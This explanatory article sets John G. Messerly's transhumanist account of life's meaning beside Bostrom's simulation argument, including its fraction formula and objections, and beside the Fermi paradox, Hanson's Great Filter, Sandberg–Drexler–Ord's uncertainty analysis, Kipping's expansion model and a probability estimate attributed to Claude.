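# John G. Messerly on the simulation argument and the Fermi paradox

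## Who Messerly is and what he wrote on the two questions

John G. Messerly is an American philosopher who writes about the meaning of life and how science and technology may change it. He runs the blog *Reason and Meaning* and wrote a long survey of what philosophers, theologians and scientists have said about life's meaning. As a transhumanist, he thinks people should use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. He also holds that nobody can yet say whether life is fully meaningful, because the answer depends on how the far future turns out. The simulation argument and the Fermi paradox are relevant to his work because both bear on that future.

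The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the simulation argument in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). It concerns ancestor-simulations, computer simulations of a civilization's ancestors that are detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious. Bostrom argued that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilizations reach a "posthuman" stage of very advanced technology, almost none that reach it run ancestor-simulations, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. The claim that we live in a simulation is called the simulation hypothesis. A person can accept the argument but reject the hypothesis by holding that one of the other two claims is true.

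The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the apparent likelihood of other civilizations and the absence of any sign of them. Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" III* traces it to a lunch at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1950, where the physicist Enrico Fermi reportedly asked his colleagues, "Where is everybody?" In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson used the title phrase for whatever makes it very unlikely that dead matter becomes a civilization that spreads through space. Hanson warned that the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the worse our future chances probably are.

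The main source for Messerly's own outlook is *Cosmic Evolution and the Meaning of Life* (2015), an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Reasonable Faith's *Transhumanism and the Meaning of Life* (2015), a podcast in which the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig criticizes Messerly, quotes further passages. In the essay and the quoted passages, Messerly explains why the survival of humanity matters to him, but he does not discuss the simulation argument or the Fermi paradox.

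### Career and writings

Messerly received his doctorate in philosophy in 1992 and has taught at St. Louis University and the University of Texas at Austin, according to AbeBooks' *John G. Messerly* page. He wrote *Piaget's Conception of Evolution*, a book on Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist best known for studying how children's thinking develops. The library review magazine *Choice* named it an outstanding academic book. Messerly also wrote about Piaget's biology for the *Cambridge Companion to Piaget*. He later became interested in what we can learn about meaning in life from trends in technological and cosmic evolution.

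He has two research affiliations that fit this interest, one with the Evolution, Cognition, and Complexity Group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in Belgium and one with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), where he is an Affiliate Scholar. Live Forever Club's *John G. Messerly* profile, last updated in May 2019, describes the IEET as an international nonprofit "technoprogressive" think tank, roughly meaning that it favours new technology as a route to social progress.

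Much of his writing is for general readers. He has published in *Salon*, *Scientia Salon* and *Humanity+ Magazine*, and he blogs daily, according to Salon's *John G. Messerly* page. In its online material for a textbook, Oxford University Press lists the blog, as *Reason and Meaning (John G. Messerly website)*, beside the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article on the meaning of life.

These are the dated texts that bear most closely on his view of the future:

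| Date | Text | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | *The Meaning of Life* (book) | Summaries of other thinkers, followed by his own conclusions on death and cosmic evolution |
| By April 2015 | Articles quoted by Reasonable Faith | His own case for a transhumanist answer to the question of meaning, and an attack on Craig |
| 19 September 2015 | *Cosmic Evolution and the Meaning of Life* (IEET) | His own case, with extracts from letters by two readers |
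| 12 February 2016 | *How Science Can Make Us Immortal* (IEET) | An article on overcoming death |

The publisher describes Messerly's *The Meaning of Life: Religious, Philosophical, Transhumanist, and Scientific Perspectives* (2013) as the first book to summarize what the important contemporary theologians, philosophers and scientists have written about the meaning of life. It has 362 pages and covers nearly 100 thinkers, according to a reader's online summary.

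Messerly sorts the thinkers by their answers. Religious writers find meaning in a supernatural plan. Agnostics think the question makes no sense, or that nobody can answer it. Nihilists think life has no meaning, and naturalists look for meaning in the natural world, where people create or discover it. The last third of the book covers death, the prospect of defeating it, and whether evolution and progress make the cosmos meaningful. Bostrom appears in the part on death and meaning, among writers such as Leo Tolstoy and David Benatar.

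Much of the book is exposition, so a reader has to separate the views Messerly reports from those he holds. His own position is clearest on death, which he thinks people should try to defeat. He calls those who disagree "deathists" and thinks they fear losing a stable picture of the world in which everyone dies.

The reader who summarized the book was not persuaded. The reader points out that the wish to live forever is very old, and that on some accounts the pursuit of immortality has always been humanity's main preoccupation. If so, the defenders of death are a small minority and Messerly's view breaks with tradition less than he supposes. The reader prefers the philosopher Martin Hägglund's view that things matter to us because they are fragile and will end. According to the summary, Messerly does not address this view, though it challenges his starting point. If Hägglund is right, removing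 death might remove some of the meaning Messerly wants to protect.

### Why the future matters to his account of meaning

Transhumanism covers more than long life. Bostrom says its aims include eradicating disease, eliminating unnecessary suffering, and improving people's intellectual, physical and emotional capacities. Its themes also include space colonization and the possible creation of superintelligent machines. Messerly shares these hopes, but he ties them to the philosophical question of what it would take for a life to be fully meaningful, which technology alone does not raise.

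Messerly starts by arguing, in a passage that Reasonable Faith quotes, that a life that ends can have meaning but cannot be *fully* meaningful, because death limits how much meaning it can contain. Living forever would remove that limit, but full meaning also requires that the quality of life be unlimited. He thinks science might eventually meet both conditions. Some combination of nanotechnology, genetic engineering, artificial intelligence and robotics might overcome death in the near future, and with enough time science might go on enlarging consciousness indefinitely.

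In the September 2015 essay, Messerly considers whether any of this is likely to happen. He had concluded in an earlier paper that we have good reasons to doubt that a more meaningful reality is unfolding. Most of the academics who wrote to him thought he had been too cautious. One European philosopher suggested that most people would be better off believing in a grand cosmic vision and leaving scepticism to scholars. An English psychologist found the paper more optimistic than sceptical, and told him that reading it had been almost a religious experience.

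Messerly still had doubts when he returned to the question. He accepts that consciousness, beauty and meaning have emerged during cosmic evolution and could increase enormously, but he denies that this makes further progress inevitable. He writes that we do not know whether science and technology will "bring about a utopia, a dystopia, or hasten our destruction".

He nevertheless says humanity's purpose is to "diminish and, if possible, abolish all constraints on our being" and to remake the world so that more meaning can emerge. In everyday life, he says, this means being better thinkers, friends, lovers, artists and parents, and caring for the planet. In his view, whether life as a whole is fully meaningful depends on whether this project succeeds. Life will have been deeply meaningful all along if our descendants overcome human limitations and live fully meaningful lives, and if we are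 somehow part of that reality, but not if they fail.

It follows that, for Messerly, human extinction would end the lives of the people then alive and also mean that life was not meaningful, however well earlier generations had lived. He therefore has reason to care about the simulation argument and the Fermi paradox, since each offers indirect evidence about how often civilizations like ours reach an advanced future. His own evidence, the record of cosmic evolution so far, cannot show how often this happens.

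A reader could resist the conclusion in several ways, for example by arguing that people create meaning by caring about things and acting on that care. On this view, the meaning of a friendship or a piece of work does not depend on whether the far future goes well. Messerly partly agrees, because he grants that mortal lives can be meaningful. The disagreement is over whether such lives lack a further, complete kind of meaning, and whether anyone should mind lacking it.

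The condition that we must "somehow" be part of the eventual good outcome is also a problem, because Messerly does not explain in the essay how people who died long before could meet it. The English psychologist, by contrast, was content to contribute to a future he would not see.

Craig agrees with Messerly that full meaning requires both immortality and unlimited goodness, but he thinks only God can provide them. The stars will eventually burn out and the universe will run down until no organism or machine can function, even if technology prolongs life and people escape the death of the Sun by moving elsewhere. Craig also objects that a larger consciousness need not be a better one, since an infinite consciousness could be evil, and that Messerly asserts the purpose of life without arguing for it.

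The objection about the end of the universe is a serious problem for Messerly because he himself holds that complete meaning requires infinite time. If present physics is right about the very distant future, even a civilization that avoids every disaster may never attain such meaning. He still has a case for survival, though. According to the reader's summary, he also holds that longer lives are generally more meaningful than shorter ones, and a future of billions of years could contain far more of what he values than one that ends this century. The objection about evil is less damaging, since he already allows that technology may lead to a dystopia.

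His confidence varies between texts. In the article attacking Craig, he writes that science and technology will "probably" deliver immortality. Elsewhere he says there are no guarantees, and that even if a glorious future awaits our descendants, we may not be part of it. The more cautious statements fit better with the September 2015 essay, where he treats the good future as something to hope and work for.

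### The posthuman stage and existential risk

Bostrom and Messerly both use the word "posthuman", but in different senses. Bostrom calls a civilization posthuman when it has most of the technology that we can currently show to be consistent with physical law and with limits on materials and energy. Such a civilization could turn planets into enormously powerful computers. Bostrom sets no date for reaching this stage, and his argument works equally well if it is hundreds of thousands of years away.

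Bostrom defines "posthuman" by technical capability, not by whether anyone's life goes well. Messerly's "post-human" descendants have overcome human limitations and live fully meaningful lives. A civilization could therefore be posthuman in Bostrom's sense and still fall short of Messerly's hopes, for example if a small group used the technology to oppress everyone else. Evidence that many civilizations reach Bostrom's stage would be encouraging for Messerly, but it would not show that they had achieved the purpose he describes.

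The term "existential risk" covers both ways of failing. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom applies it to dangers that could wipe out humanity or "destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life". He separates these from personal and local dangers, and from global hazards that humanity can endure. Ordinary risk management is ineffective against existential risks, most obviously because nobody can learn from an extinction and do better next time.

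Under the second half of the definition, a permanent dystopia could be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people remained alive, because it would close off most of what humanity might have become. Two of the three outcomes that Messerly says we cannot rule out, destruction and permanent dystopia, would count as existential catastrophes. A temporary dystopia would not, since later generations could recover and resume the project.

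## Bostrom's simulation argument and Messerly's response

Bostrom argues that if advanced civilizations can run vast numbers of ancestor-simulations, and even a small share of these civilizations do so, then simulated people will greatly outnumber people in the original, unsimulated world. Anyone who cannot tell which group they are in should then expect to be in the larger one. This conclusion does not follow if almost no civilizations reach the posthuman stage (the extinction claim) or if almost none of those that reach it run ancestor-simulations (the abstention claim).

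Messerly's 2015 essay does not show which claim he favours or whether he thinks simulated lives have less meaning. But his remarks there about consciousness and purpose have implications for people in a simulation, some of which depend on the details of Bostrom's argument.

### Minds and computing power

The argument works only if simulated people are conscious. Otherwise none of us could be one of them, however many simulations there were. Bostrom therefore assumes substrate-independence, the idea that a mind can run on a computer as well as on a brain. He needs only a weaker claim, that a computer would produce conscious experience if it copied the brain's processes in enough detail, for example down to individual synapses, the junctions between nerve cells.

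Chemicals smaller than a synapse also affect thought and learning. Bostrom (2003) accepts this, but assumes that these chemicals affect experience only by changing the brain's computation. A person who thinks that consciousness requires living tissue can reject this assumption, and therefore the argument, regardless of how much computing power is available.

Estimates of how much computing a brain does differ by a factor of about a thousand. The roboticist Hans Moravec scaled up from the retina to get roughly 10^14 operations per second. Bostrom counted synapses and how often they fire, and got 10^16 to 10^17. If about 100 billion people have lived for an average of 50 years each, as Bostrom assumed, then on the highest of these estimates all the thinking in human history comes to roughly 10^37 operations.

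Future computers could do far more than this. The futurist George Dvorsky collected several estimates, including Robert Bradbury's rough figure of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Such a machine could run every human mind in history in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Eric Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube would perform 10^21 operations per second, and the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated an upper bound of 5 × 10^50 for a computer weighing one kilogram. These figures are speculative, but the planet-sized computer would still need less than two minutes for the same task if Bradbury's estimate were a million times too high.

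Simulating the surroundings also takes computing power, and a whole universe may be impossible to simulate in full detail. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, grants this but says a simulation only has to look real to the people inside it. The simulators could leave out distant or very small objects and fill in the details when somebody looked or ran an experiment, much as video games draw only what a player can see. If someone noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit that person's memory or restart from an earlier point. Bostrom therefore thinks the astrophysicist Franco Vazza missed the point when he argued in 2025 that simulating our universe is nearly impossible.

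To use these shortcuts, the simulators need fast hardware and a way to keep track of what each person could notice. Bostrom expects superintelligent AI to do the tracking.

### The share of simulated people

Bostrom next calculates what fraction of all people with experiences like ours live in simulations. He calls this fraction f_sim, and it depends on three quantities:

- f_P is the share of civilizations that reach the posthuman stage.
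- f_I is the share of posthuman civilizations that run ancestor-simulations.
- N is the average number of ancestor-simulations that each of those civilizations runs.

Suppose that an average of H people live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman. For every civilization there are then H unsimulated people and, on average, f_P × f_I × N × H simulated ones. Dividing the simulated people by the total gives a fraction in which H cancels out:

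f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Now suppose that only 1% of civilizations become posthuman and only 1% of those run ancestor-simulations, so that f_P and f_I are both 0.01. The result then depends on N:

| Simulations per simulating civilization (N) | Simulated people for each unsimulated person | f_sim |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | about 9% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | about 99% |

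The estimates of computing power make a very large N plausible. If a planet-sized computer can run all of human thought in an instant, a civilization that takes any interest in ancestor-simulations could run millions of them. The fraction f_sim can then stay low only if f_P is extremely close to zero, which is the extinction claim, or f_I is, which is the abstention claim. If neither is, almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

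The formula does not determine which of these is the case, so the argument alone does not support the simulation hypothesis. It does rule out believing both that our descendants may well run many ancestor-simulations and that we are almost certainly not living in one.

The calculation has a gap at the step where H cancels. Civilizations that run simulations might have had small populations before they became posthuman, while other civilizations had enormous ones. Simulated people could then be a minority even if there were many simulations. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki fixed the gap in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011) while keeping the three-way conclusion.

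An infinite universe causes a different problem, because it might contain infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many unsimulated ones, and the ratio between two infinite numbers has no definite value. Bostrom suggests using densities instead. He would take a sphere centered on the place where the computer running our simulation would be, measure the fraction of observers inside it who are simulated, and find the value that fraction approaches as the sphere grows. He set the infinite case aside in the original paper.

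### Applying the fraction to ourselves

The fraction f_sim describes a population, so a further principle has to connect it to what any one person should believe. Bostrom's (2009) third claim in *The Simulation Argument* is that almost all people with our sorts of experiences live in simulations. He argues separately that anyone who accepts this should be very confident that they live in one.

Bostrom bases the second step on what he calls the bland indifference principle. If some percentage of the people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, you should take that percentage as the probability that you live in a simulation. He compares this with a DNA sequence that has no noticeable effects. If 30% of people carry the sequence and you have not been tested, you should think there is a 30% chance that you carry it.

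Some people reply that we may live very early in history, before anyone has built a simulation. Bostrom agrees that this is possible but thinks it is improbable if simulated people will eventually be the great majority. Neither the early people nor the simulated ones can tell which group they belong to, and if they all guessed that they were early, nearly all of them would be wrong.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson rejected the indifference step in a 2003 article. He distinguished four readings of the principle and argued that none of them supports Bostrom's conclusion. He later called the article a refutation in *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber.

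Part of the dispute concerns externalism, the view that a person's evidence depends on their actual connection to the world as well as how things seem to them. On this view, a person who sees a real tree has evidence that a simulated person looking at a simulated tree lacks, even if the two experiences feel alike. If our evidence differs from that of simulated people in this way, we have no obvious reason to treat ourselves as random members of a group that includes them.

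In *The simulation argument*, Bostrom (2005) replied to Weatherson about externalism and about how the simulation argument differs from older sceptical ones, such as the suggestion that you might be a brain in a vat. While a sceptic starts from doubt and asks for a reason to remove it, Bostrom assumes that the world is roughly as we think it is and argues that our ordinary evidence about computers and physics gives us reason to accept the three-way conclusion.

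This answers the charge that the argument only restates familiar scepticism. It is less effective against a determined externalist, who can accept that most people with our experiences live in simulations and still say that seeing a real tree shows that she does not live in one. But every simulated person could say the same with equal confidence and be wrong. The disagreement is about whether evidence you cannot tell from a counterfeit should make you more confident, and philosophers have not settled this.

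Bostrom's reply also covers a challenge based on "grue"-like predicates. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for an artificial category, roughly things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Sorting people into equally artificial categories can give different fractions, so a rule for matching beliefs to fractions must specify which categories count. A defender can say that "simulated" and "unsimulated" are natural categories, but that is an additional assumption.

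Another objection is that the argument undermines itself. Its evidence about computing power comes from the world we observe, and if that world is a simulation, the evidence may not apply to the world outside. Bostrom replies that the three-way conclusion holds in either case. If we live in a simulation, the simulation hypothesis is true. If we do not, our evidence about computers is reliable and the argument works. However, people in a simulation still could not know how many simulations the computers outside could run.

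### Simulations inside simulations

A simulated civilization might become posthuman and run simulations of its own. In *Nick Bostrom on Technology*, Bostrom compares this to a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. Virtual machines can run other virtual machines, with no fixed limit on the number of layers.

The physicist Sean Carroll, who interviewed Bostrom in Preposterous Universe's *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, saw a difficulty in this. A simulated world has less computing power than the world that runs it, so each further layer must be coarser, until one is too coarse to contain simulations with conscious people. If each civilization runs many simulations, most simulated civilizations will be in that bottom layer. A typical observer should therefore expect to live in a world that can't create simulated people. But the argument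 began from our expectation that civilizations like ours could learn to create them, so its conclusion seems to contradict its starting point.

Bostrom accepts something close to Carroll's picture. He expects simulators to stop simulated civilizations from using excessive computing power, or to end them soon after they start. Most civilizations would then be "leaf nodes", his term for those that live in a simulation but never run one. The argument still holds because it requires that unsimulated civilizations could run simulations, not that we run them ourselves. Bostrom's answer to the self-undermining objection applies here too.

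Carroll's point does weaken a popular version of the argument, which holds that because video games keep improving, we will soon simulate people and are therefore probably simulated ourselves. It also complicates Bostrom's claim that if we create ancestor-simulations, we will have strong evidence against both the extinction claim and the abstention claim, and will have to conclude that we live in a simulation. If simulators nearly always stop civilizations before that point, a civilization that had completed many ancestor-simulations would have some reason to think that nobody was simulating it.

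In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris uses levels of simulation to question how we should divide our confidence among the three claims. An unsimulated posthuman civilization is at level 0, and the simulations it creates directly are at level 1. Harris sees no obvious reason why simulated people could not create further levels. He concludes that the abstention claim has the most support, which leaves little probability for the simulation hypothesis.

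Levels of simulation could favour the abstention claim because a posthuman civilization could apply Bostrom's reasoning to itself. It would suspect that it was in a simulation, and that its simulators might shut it down if it used too much computing power by running millions of simulations of its own. Civilizations with very different values would therefore all have reason to abstain out of caution, including unsimulated ones, since they could not tell that they were safe.

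The reply is that nearly all posthuman civilizations would have to be this cautious. If 1% of civilizations become posthuman and each simulating civilization runs a million simulations, f_I must fall to about one in a million before f_sim drops to 1%. A few reckless civilizations could keep simulated people in the majority. Even if Harris is right, his conclusion does not refute the simulation argument, because abstention is one of the three possibilities Bostrom allows.

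### Bostrom's present position

Bostrom still considers the argument "basically sound". He gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but usually declines to name a number, partly because it would suggest more precision than he has. He thinks the evidence for and against each of the three claims is weak, so each deserves some real probability. People often tell him that the argument is right and that one of the claims is obviously true, but they disagree about which. He thinks many of them are overconfident.

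Bostrom does not expect a simple experiment to settle whether we live in a simulation. Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage suggested that the directions of very high-energy cosmic rays might reveal that space is a computational grid. Bostrom doubts that superintelligent simulators would model space in such a crude and wasteful way, and they could alter the readings anyway. He also shares the philosopher Preston Greene's worry that clear proof could be dangerous. If the simulators wanted to study how unsimulated civilizations develop, a population that had discovered the truth would be less useful to them, and they might shut it down. Philosophical arguments do not carry this risk, since unsimulated civilizations would discover them too.

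### Meaning in a simulated life

Living in a simulation would not make our experiences unreal. Bostrom says that the world we know would still be part of reality, along with the computer running it and the civilization that built the computer. He thinks we should behave roughly the same way whether or not we are in a simulation, including being kind to other people and animals. The Humanist's *Simulation Rhapsody* makes a similar case about meaning, arguing that simulated people would still love their friends and families and could still decide for themselves what is important.

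Messerly's account fits part of this view. He says that meaning derives from consciousness and freedom, and ancestor-simulations contain conscious people by definition. Their freedom is more doubtful, because simulators who can edit people's memories have a kind of control over them that nobody has in an unsimulated world, even if the simulators never use it.

The larger difficulty is that, if Bostrom is right about leaf nodes, the simulators would probably stop a simulated civilization as it approached the technology needed for Messerly's project of overcoming human limits. Its people could still have good and meaningful lives, but not *fully* meaningful ones in Messerly's sense.

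The simulation hypothesis might help Messerly explain how people who died long ago could be part of the eventual good future. Bostrom considers it a real possibility that simulated people could have an afterlife in another simulation or at another level of reality. He also notes that ending a simulated civilization would not necessarily end the individuals in it. The dead could then take part in a better future, but only if the simulators wanted them to, and the simulation argument gives no reason to expect that they would.

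Messerly's recent notes bear on the question indirectly. In *The Arrow and the Leap*, the neuroscientist W. Alex Foxworthy (2026) argues that complex things persist through their pattern and not their material, which is close to substrate-independence. Messerly reprinted the essay on his blog with comments. He says it matches much but not all of his own thinking, and he does not comment on that passage, so he may not accept the idea. He does agree with Foxworthy that nobody can rule out intelligence finding a way to survive the running down of the universe. The simulation hypothesis would add one such possibility, because the physics we observe might not apply outside the simulation.

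## The Fermi paradox, the Great Filter and Messerly's response

One of the three possibilities in Bostrom's simulation argument is that almost no civilizations reach the posthuman stage. Astronomy provides some evidence on this. A very advanced civilization might spread from star to star and visibly change the places it settled, but nobody has found any sign of one.

Fermi's question at the 1950 lunch came out of a conversation about flying saucers. One of those present remembered the wording as "Don't you ever wonder where everybody is?", according to the Taipei Times (2026). Fermi never published anything on interstellar travel. Robert Gray thinks that later writers misunderstood Fermi and that there is no paradox, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Fermi Question* (2015).

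The argument now named after Fermi owes more to the physicists Michael Hart and Frank Tipler than to Fermi. In papers written between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s, they argued that other civilizations would have had time to develop spaceflight and self-replicating machines, and so would have reached Earth long ago. Since none had, Hart and Tipler concluded that we are alone (Williams, 2026, *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*).

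### Why slow travel is enough

The Milky Way is more than ten billion years old and about 100,000 light-years across. A ship moving at 1% of the speed of light could cross it in about ten million years, and one as slow as the Voyager probes in under two billion, according to *Where is everybody?* (2026), an analysis of the paradox by Anthropic's AI model Claude.

Settlers would have to stop along the way, but even with long stops they could cross the galaxy in about 1% of its age. If they travel at 1% of the speed of light between stars ten light-years apart, and spend 10,000 years at each star before sending out new ships, each stage takes 11,000 years. Crossing the galaxy takes 10,000 stages, or 110 million years, so a civilization that started a billion years before us would have finished long ago.

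In *The Great Filter*, Hanson argues that even if most aliens would rather stay at home, a few willing colonists are enough. On Earth, somebody has usually filled each new niche even when others held back. Imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, but its European competitors did not. He argues that even people absorbed in virtual reality would eventually want more matter and energy to run better computers. He also expects settlers to leave visible traces, for example by putting so many solar collectors around a star that its light changes.

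Carl Sagan and William Newman objected in 1983 that Hart and Tipler overestimated how fast colonies would spread. They also doubted that civilizations would want unlimited expansion or that colonies would last for millions of years. Hanson's reply about competition answers part of this objection, but he grants that it applies only while a society lets many of its members act on different views. A single authority that controlled every launch could keep a civilization at home, but it would have to do so for a very long time, and the same would have to happen in every other civilization.

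Freitas (1985), in *There Is No Fermi Paradox*, argued that failing to observe something does not prove that it doesn't exist, and that the record of observations was too thin to support that conclusion anyway. The first point has little force against a probabilistic version of the argument, which holds only that silence makes widespread settlement less likely. The second still matters for small or hidden settlements. Hanson accepts that small colonies in the asteroid belt would be hard to detect, though he thinks we would know if somebody had restructured most of the belt.

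### Hanson's chain of steps

Hanson divides the path from dead matter to a visible, expanding civilization into nine steps:

1. a suitable star system
2. a molecule that can reproduce, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. our present stage
9. an expansion that colonizes much of the universe

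He does not claim the list is complete. The chance of getting through the whole list is the product of the chances at each step, and the Great Filter is whatever makes that product so small.

The size of the filter depends on how many planets had a chance to pass it. Suppose there are 10 billion suitable planets and none has produced a visible expansion. If each had a 1 in a billion chance of producing one, we would expect about ten expansions, and the probability of seeing none would be less than 1 in 20,000. Each planet's chance of passing all the steps is therefore probably no higher than about 1 in 10 billion.

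This limit applies to the whole path, so easier steps behind us imply harder ones ahead:

| Chance of reaching our stage | Planets expected to reach it | Highest likely chance of going on to expand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 | no useful limit |

In the first row, about 10 million civilizations have reached our stage and none has visibly expanded. This is a late filter, which would be a bad sign for our descendants' chances of settling the galaxy. In the last row the filter is early, and we can't infer anything about those chances from the empty sky.

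Hanson concludes that at least one group of experts must be wrong if the universe is as empty as it looks. Biologists have offered plausible explanations of how each past step could happen without much luck, and technological optimists have given plausible reasons to expect that our descendants will spread through space.

Hanson uses an example about locks to show why we cannot identify the hard steps by checking which ones took longest on Earth. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, one after another. The locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick, so the person will almost certainly fail. In the rare cases where they open all five in time, the last three take an average of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours. The fifth lock is a hundred times harder than the third but takes about as long, because any attempt in which it took much longer would have run out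 of time.

Earth's history may be a similar rare success. We could not be here to study it if any step had taken too long, so we can infer little about how hard a step was from how quickly it happened. Life appeared within about half a billion years of the Earth cooling, which people often take as a sign that life starts easily. It could also have been an extremely improbable event that happened early here.

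The model predicts that hard steps will be spread fairly evenly over the time available. Hanson found about five roughly equal periods between major changes in the fossil record, which loosely fits this prediction. But some of these changes may have had other causes. For example, complex cells became common at about the time the atmosphere filled with oxygen, and may have evolved much earlier in populations too small to leave fossils.

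### Why life on Mars would be bad news

In *Where Are They?* (2008), Bostrom applied this reasoning to the search for life on Mars and said he hoped it would find nothing. If life had started independently on two planets in one solar system, it would probably be common in the galaxy, and the first few steps could not contain most of the filter. More of the filter would have to lie in later steps, some of which may be ahead of us.

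Suppose, for illustration, you think there is a 50% chance that the filter lies mainly at the origin of life, a 30% chance that it lies mainly between simple cells and humans, and a 20% chance that it is still to come. If a discovery rules out the first option, the other two remain in the ratio 3 to 2, so the chance that the filter is still to come rises from 20% to 40%, although nothing about our civilization has changed.

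More complex life on Mars would be worse news. Bacteria would rule out only the earliest steps as the Great Filter, whereas the fossil of an animal with a skeleton would rule out nearly all of the steps before intelligence. But this reasoning requires that life began independently on Mars and Earth. Meteorites have carried rock from Mars to Earth, so microbes on both planets could descend from a single origin, and finding them would then be little evidence of how easily life begins.

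### Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on uncertainty

Hanson and Bostrom assume that the lack of evidence for alien civilizations is surprising. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that it is not, and that the surprise comes from mishandling uncertainty. Sandberg's *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* describes their paper of the same name.

The mistake concerns the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation and the share of habitable planets on which life begins. As Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) explains, there are so many stars that even a very small chance of aliens at each one seems to imply thousands of civilizations nearby. People usually get this result by using a single best guess for each factor, which hides the possibility that one or more of the guesses is far too high.

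Sandberg, Drexler and Ord illustrate the problem with a simplified galaxy of 100 billion stars. A star has to pass nine tests to produce a civilization, and all we know is that the chance of passing each test is between 0 and 0.2. If we use the midpoint of 0.1 for each test, the chance per star is 1 in a billion, so we should expect 100 civilizations, and an empty galaxy would be practically impossible.

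Suppose instead that we draw each chance at random from its range and repeat this many times. The average number of civilizations is still 100, but most of that average comes from a minority of draws with very high numbers. Half of the draws give fewer than nine civilizations, and about 21% give none. Both calculations use the same knowledge of the galaxy, but only the second accounts for how limited that knowledge is.

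The real uncertainty is much greater than in this example, especially about the origin of life, where scientific knowledge is compatible with rates that differ by dozens of powers of ten. The three researchers used ranges that reflect this and took the lack of visible aliens into account. They put the probability that we are alone in the Milky Way at between 53% and 99.6%, and the probability that we are alone in the observable universe at between 39% and 85%.

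These results depend on how wide the ranges are. A biologist who was confident that life starts easily would use a narrower range for that factor and would again find the silence surprising. Evidence that life began independently on Mars would justify such confidence, and Bostrom's argument would still hold in that case. Until such a discovery, the three researchers have a good case that an early filter needs no special explanation. They also deny that the silence is strong evidence that humanity is doomed.

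### Expansion between galaxies

In a 2026 paper, David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, extended Hart and Tipler's argument from the Milky Way to the whole universe. He considers any "artificial infection" that spreads through space, which could be a colonization programme, self-reproducing machines, a pathogen or something nobody has imagined. A galaxy becomes infected when an infection starts there or arrives from elsewhere.

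Kipping's model has three parameters: the rate at which infections arise (λ), the speed at which they spread (u) and how long they have been spreading (t). In a simpler version that ignores the expansion of the universe, infections start at random at a rate of λ per unit of volume and time, and the average number that could have reached a given galaxy is (π/3) × λ × u³ × t⁴. The probability that the galaxy has escaped infection is e raised to minus that number. Doubling the time multiplies the average number by 16, and even very rare infections eventually reach almost everywhere.

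In the real universe, distant galaxies are moving away from one another, which makes them harder to reach. Williams reports that Kipping expected this to isolate most galaxies and was surprised to find that probes travelling at only 10% of the speed of light still led to infected universes. Infections start in different places, so each has to spread only as far as its neighbours, not across the whole universe.

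Kipping reasons that something in this scenario must be wrong, since we exist and nobody has taken over our galaxy. The model does not show what is wrong. Intelligent life could be extremely rare, or common but never spread for long, as Sagan and Newman suggested.

A selection effect may also make our existence weaker evidence than it seems. If infections prevent people like us from evolving, everyone like us lives in an uninfected galaxy, even if such galaxies are very unusual. Observing other galaxies provides a separate check, because light from a galaxy infected by slow probes would reach us long before the probes did. Astronomers have not found a galaxy that looks settled.

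Hanson and three colleagues used this selection effect to explain why humans appeared so early in the life of the universe. Moore (2022) reviewed their paper in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* and called it a significant advance. "Loud" aliens expand quickly and visibly change the space they occupy. They will eventually fill the places where later civilizations might have evolved, so a civilization like ours has to appear early or not at all. If loud aliens travel at close to the speed of light, we would not see them until shortly before they arrived, so they could already be expanding far away even though our sky looks empty.

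### Claude's estimate

In an October 2026 analysis, Claude tried to estimate the probabilities of the main explanations for the Fermi paradox. It simulated 2 million universes, choosing values for unknowns such as the number of habitable planets and the chance that a civilization keeps spreading. It then checked which universes fitted four observations: the timing of life on Earth, the lack of visible settlers here, the lack of galaxies where someone is collecting the starlight, and 60 years of radio searches without a detection.

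| Explanation | Before the observations | After them |
|---|---|---|
| No one else in the visible universe | 26% | 39% |
| Others elsewhere, but none in the Milky Way or on the way | 21% | 33% |
| Others in the Milky Way who never kept spreading | 10% | 16% |
| Spreading, but not here yet | 3% | 4% |
| Here, but hard to spot | 3% | 4% |
| Here and hiding | 1% | 2% |
| Here and obvious | 36% | under 1% |

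The main result is the sum of the first two rows, a 73% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way with nobody on the way from another galaxy. (The rounded figures add up to 72%.) These two explanations started at 47%, and nearly all of the increase comes from ruling out the last row, obvious settlement. That leaves 64% of the original total, and 47% is 73% of 64%.

The result therefore depends mostly on the starting assumptions. When Claude varied these at random in 400 further runs, the typical answer was 56%, and 90% of the answers fell between 26% and 78%. Under the assumptions of other well-known views, the figure ranged from 13% to 94%.

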